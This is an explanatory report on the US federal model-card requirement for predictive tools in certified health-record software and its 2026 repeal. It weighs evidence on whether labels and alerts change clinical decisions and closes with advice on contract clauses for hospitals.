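The US rule for health-record software was more detailed than the one that covered European radiology products. From January 2025, a company that supplied predictive tools inside certified record software had to give its customers a model card for each tool, with 31 items of information including its intended use, its intended patients and the uses to avoid. In October 2026 the federal office that wrote the rule repealed this requirement, which ends on December 28.

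The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification program for health-record software. The program is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software (Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

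### Which tools needed a card

The 2024 rule, HTI-1, covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that this definition did not depend on a tool's risk or intended use. A model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment needed a card, as did one that predicts sepsis. Epic's deterioration and sepsis scores are the kind of tool the rule covered.

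The record company had to complete a card only for tools it supplied as part of its own certified software. For tools that hospitals built themselves or bought from other companies, the regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions*, required only that the record software let certain staff enter and edit the same items. A hospital with two sepsis scores, one from its record company and one from a start-up, might have had a completed card for the first and a blank form for the second.

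### The 31 items

The regulation sorted the items into nine groups. It let companies mark some items as unavailable, as long as the software showed that the information was missing.

| Group | Items | Could be marked unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Purpose: intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | 4 | 0 |
| Cautioned out-of-scope uses, known risks and limits | 2 | 0 |
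| Training data and inputs | 4 | 0 |
| Steps taken to make the output fair | 2 | 0 |
| How an external validation was done, by whom and on whom | 4 | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring, including results on local data | 4 | 2 |
| Schedule for updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

The six items on purpose and out-of-scope use were mandatory, a clear improvement on Epic's earlier model briefs, which gave little information about limits. The item on the tool's role covered whether the output informs, augments or replaces a clinician's management of the patient. Stroke teams lose this distinction when they treat a triage alert as a diagnosis.

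The card was weaker on evidence. All four items on external validation were optional, and so were the accuracy figures from outside data. A company could therefore meet the rule by naming "hospitalized adults" as the intended patients and reporting only the tool's accuracy on data from the hospitals where it was trained. A buyer would still have seen that the outside results were missing. The card had no item for the alert threshold the developer had tested, although a tool's sensitivity means little without it.

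HTI-1 also required companies to analyze and reduce risks in eight areas, including validity, reliability, security and privacy, for each tool they supplied.

### Who could open a card

The record software had to make the card available in plain language to "a limited set of identified users", whom each hospital chose. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) described the information as going to end users, by direct display or through a link. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) describes a duty to display it to clinicians at the point of care.

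The regulation did not require hospitals to give clinicians on the wards access to the model cards. A hospital could limit access to the five members of its AI committee, and both the hospital and the software company would have complied. A nurse responding to a sepsis alert might therefore have had no way to open the card. ONC later argued that clinicians didn't use the cards, but its own rule had left that use optional.

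### The repeal

In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. It scaled this back after public comments, and Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version removes 14 and revises seven. The final version still repeals the model card requirement and the risk-management duties.

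California Department of Justice (2026), in a comment opposing the change, quotes the four reasons that ONC gave in its proposal:

- Most clinical users "lack the time or technical background" to use the information. ONC had found no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened or edited an item.
- The benefits that ONC had predicted in 2024 had not appeared, and no published research showed that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI.
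- Other technology companies sold similar tools without having to meet the same requirements.
- Removing the burden would promote innovation.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule repeats the argument that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. It adds that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The opening pages of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), call the removed requirements "burdensome and unnecessary" and predict that developers will have more time for what providers need.

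ONC expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. Pennic's figures show that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. The total covers everything the rule removes or revises, so it is not an estimate of what the model cards alone cost.

The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade group, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its statement does not mention the cards. Most of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some agreed with ONC that clinicians at the bedside rarely read a card, but said its real readers were the hospital staff responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. Nonalgorithmic adds that the card gave a hospital a record to compare the tool's later performance against.

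In August 2022, the California attorney general's office began asking hospitals how they checked commercial decision tools for racial bias. Many said they relied on the vendor's word that the tools were unbiased and could see little of how the tools worked because vendors treated the details as proprietary. The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 members who answered rated AI transparency as important.

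Neither side had counted how often anyone used the cards. ONC's first argument rests on an absence of evidence, but ONC made it when the rule had been in force for less than a year, which left little time to run and publish a study. California's inquiry began more than two years before vendors had to supply cards, so it shows that hospitals lacked the information but not that the cards supplied it. The CHAI survey measured opinions among people who had already joined a group that promotes transparency. Health-record companies could have answered part of the question by counting how often users opened each card and recording those users' jobs.

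ONC's third argument, about unequal treatment, is a fair description of the rule. California replied that ONC should not lower its standard to that of the least regulated company, and suggested revising the cards if providers found them hard to use. ONC could have shortened the card to the six mandatory items on purpose and out-of-scope use, which make up less than a fifth of the list and cost little to update.

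### Whether labels change what clinicians do

HTI-1 borrowed the idea of a standard label from earlier work. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) presents a one-page "Model Facts" label, based on drug labels, for a sepsis model at Duke University. The label summarizes how the model works, how well it performed and on whom, how to use it and when not to. The paper does not test whether seeing the label changes clinicians' decisions.

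Studies of other kinds of information shown beside an AI result are not encouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure from patient descriptions. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

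Some of the clinicians also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind the model's answer. With the biased model, the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the disease. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 without these images, and the difference could easily be chance. A statement of scope differs from an explanation of one result, and a plain sentence such as "not tested on patients over 80" might work better than a highlighted image. But most of the harm remained even though these clinicians could see a sign that the model was wrong.

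Drug warnings have a longer record and, like intended-use statements, name patients who should not receive a product that doctors are free to prescribe. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened its warnings on cisapride, a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythms in people with certain illnesses or on certain other medicines. The label warning became more prominent, and the maker wrote to doctors. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared prescriptions at three sites in the year before and the year after. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26% to 24% at one site, 30% to 28% at another and 60% to 58% at the third. The maker withdrew cisapride from general sale in the United States in 2000.

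Warnings often change how much doctors prescribe. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of warnings about 16 drugs or drug classes. Warnings about a particular drug tended to cut its use sharply. When the FDA instead advised doctors to keep prescribing but monitor patients more closely, prescribing fell, and monitoring rose only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced use in other groups too.

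Antidepressants are the best-known example. From 2003 the FDA warned that they might increase suicidal thoughts in children and adolescents. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) found that by the second year after the warnings, use was 31% below the earlier trend in adolescents and 14.5% below it in adults, whom the warnings did not cover.

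Drug warnings have reduced use more reliably than they have redirected it, and a statement about out-of-scope patients is meant to redirect use. A hospital that wants a sepsis score to run in adult wards but not in the maternity ward can't expect a paragraph in a manual to achieve that.

### Warnings on the screen and cards in a committee

Software can also warn clinicians at the moment of decision, as hospital systems already do for drug allergies, doses and interactions. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many overrides are reasonable, because the alerts fire for trivial risks or for drug combinations a doctor chose deliberately.

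Making the alert harder to dismiss strongly affects what clinicians order, but it can also delay treatment that patients need. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert blocked orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, which can cause serious bleeding when taken together. Clinicians dropped the order in 111 of 194 cases (57%), compared with 20 of 148 (14%) under standard practice. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

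A committee that reads a model card before buying a tool has hours instead of seconds to consider it, can ask the vendor questions, and makes one decision that covers every patient. If the card shows that a score was built only on adults, the committee can have the hospital's technicians switch it off on the children's ward.

The evidence about committees is thin because the studies above all concern individual clinicians. A researcher could test committees cheaply. For example, 40 hospital committees could receive a vendor's presentation of the same fictional tool, which would be unsuitable for some of each hospital's patients, and half of the committees could also receive a model card. If 15 of the 20 committees with the card noticed the problem and five of the 20 without it did, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The result would bear directly on the dispute over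 HTI-5, which ONC decided on the evidence about clinicians.

### What still requires a statement of scope

After December 28, several US rules still touch on what a tool is for, but none replaces the model card for software that is not reviewed as a medical device.

| Source of the duty | Software covered | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Software that counts as a medical device | The maker states the indications for use and gives doctors directions for them |
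| Federal nondiscrimination rule | Decision tools used by federally funded providers | The provider looks for tools that use traits such as race, sex or age |
| State law | Varies | Mostly bans on particular harmful or misleading uses |
| Voluntary model cards | Tools whose makers choose to publish one | Whatever the card's format includes |
| Purchase contract | Any tool a hospital buys | Whatever the hospital and vendor agree |

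The FDA's requirements are the strictest, but they apply only to software that counts as a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for clinicians is not a device if it does not analyze medical images or signals, works from medical information such as that in the patient's record, supports or offers recommendations to a clinician, and lets the clinician review the basis for those recommendations, so that the clinician need not rely mainly on the software.

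The FDA's 2022 guidance on this test classified software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device. In April 2024 the agency authorized one such product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, whose indication for use is public. Health-record companies have nevertheless supplied sepsis scores to hospitals without device review. In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance in software makers' favor, and it no longer intends to enforce device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

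ONC said the FDA was the right agency to oversee algorithm safety in the same year that the FDA narrowed the range of software it planned to oversee. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for many tools inside health-record software.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled software that is regulated as a medical device. It recommends that labeling disclose the use of AI and describe the device's inputs, outputs, performance and known limits, and it includes a sample model card. The draft is not binding, and a maker that follows it will still be describing the product it submitted, which may not include any information about a particular hospital's patients.

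The nondiscrimination rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. HTI-1 made this easier by requiring the model card to show whether a tool used such inputs. California argues that compliance becomes much harder without that requirement. Hospitals will have to ask the vendor, and they remain responsible even if the vendor doesn't answer.

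Looking for such inputs also misses some unfair tools. The California letter describes a widely used program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs. Black patients had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated their needs. A list of sensitive inputs would not have revealed this, although a card that accurately described the output as "predicted cost" would have given a careful reader a clue. The rule also does not concern tools that fail for reasons unrelated to discrimination, such as a new virus or a change in how doctors order tests.

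State law mostly addresses misuse after it happens. An advisory that California's attorney general issued in 2025 gives examples of AI use that could break existing state law, including drafting patient notes with misleading information and double-booking patients a model predicts will miss appointments. These are limits on how a provider may use a tool, and they don't require the vendor to document whom it was tested on.

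Texas came closer to requiring a statement of scope, but only for one company. In September 2024, its attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records. The case concerned the company's claims about how rarely the software made things up. The settlement required the company to tell customers about the software's intended use, its known limits and the ways people might misuse it.

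Voluntary cards will presumably continue in some form, since nothing in HTI-5 stops a company from keeping the ones it has already written. CHAI reported using its own card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. Voluntary cards are likely to come from companies with good results to show. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that when the health department asked the sector what it wanted on AI, the answers included help with evaluating tools. Four months later, the department gave up its standard format for the information needed to begin such an evaluation.

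### Putting the card into the contract

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every model update. The full list is a reasonable starting point, but a contract can also fill the gaps that HTI-1 left. A clause might read:

> The vendor will state the patients, users, wards and alert thresholds it has tested this tool with, and the uses it advises against. If nobody outside the vendor's development sites has tested the tool, the vendor will say so. The vendor will update this statement 60 days before it changes the model, and the hospital may keep the old version until it has tested the new one. The hospital may share the statement and its own test results.

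The opening sentence adds the threshold, which the federal list omitted. The last sentence addresses the copyright restriction that kept a review of Epic's model briefs from reprinting passages. If hospitals can share what vendors tell them, a small hospital can use a larger one's findings.

Unlike the federal card, a contract lets the hospital claim a refund or cancel if the vendor's statement proves false. But a hospital that already runs its whole record system on one company's software has little leverage if that company declines a clause, and its existing contract may have years left to run. Big academic centers have lawyers and data scientists who know what to ask for. Under HTI-1, a rural hospital without such staff got the same card as those centers, but it will now get whatever the vendor's standard contract provides. Groups of hospitals that buy together could adopt one clause for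 all their members, which would spare each vendor from answering hundreds of different questionnaires.

No federal certification rule will require the record company to keep checking how a tool performs after installation, so a hospital also has to arrange for that itself. Nonalgorithmic recommends keeping a log of the alerts that staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. It cites such records from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers then approved more than half of the rest, bringing the total to 84%. The public learned this only because Medicare had kept the figures and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, sued for them.
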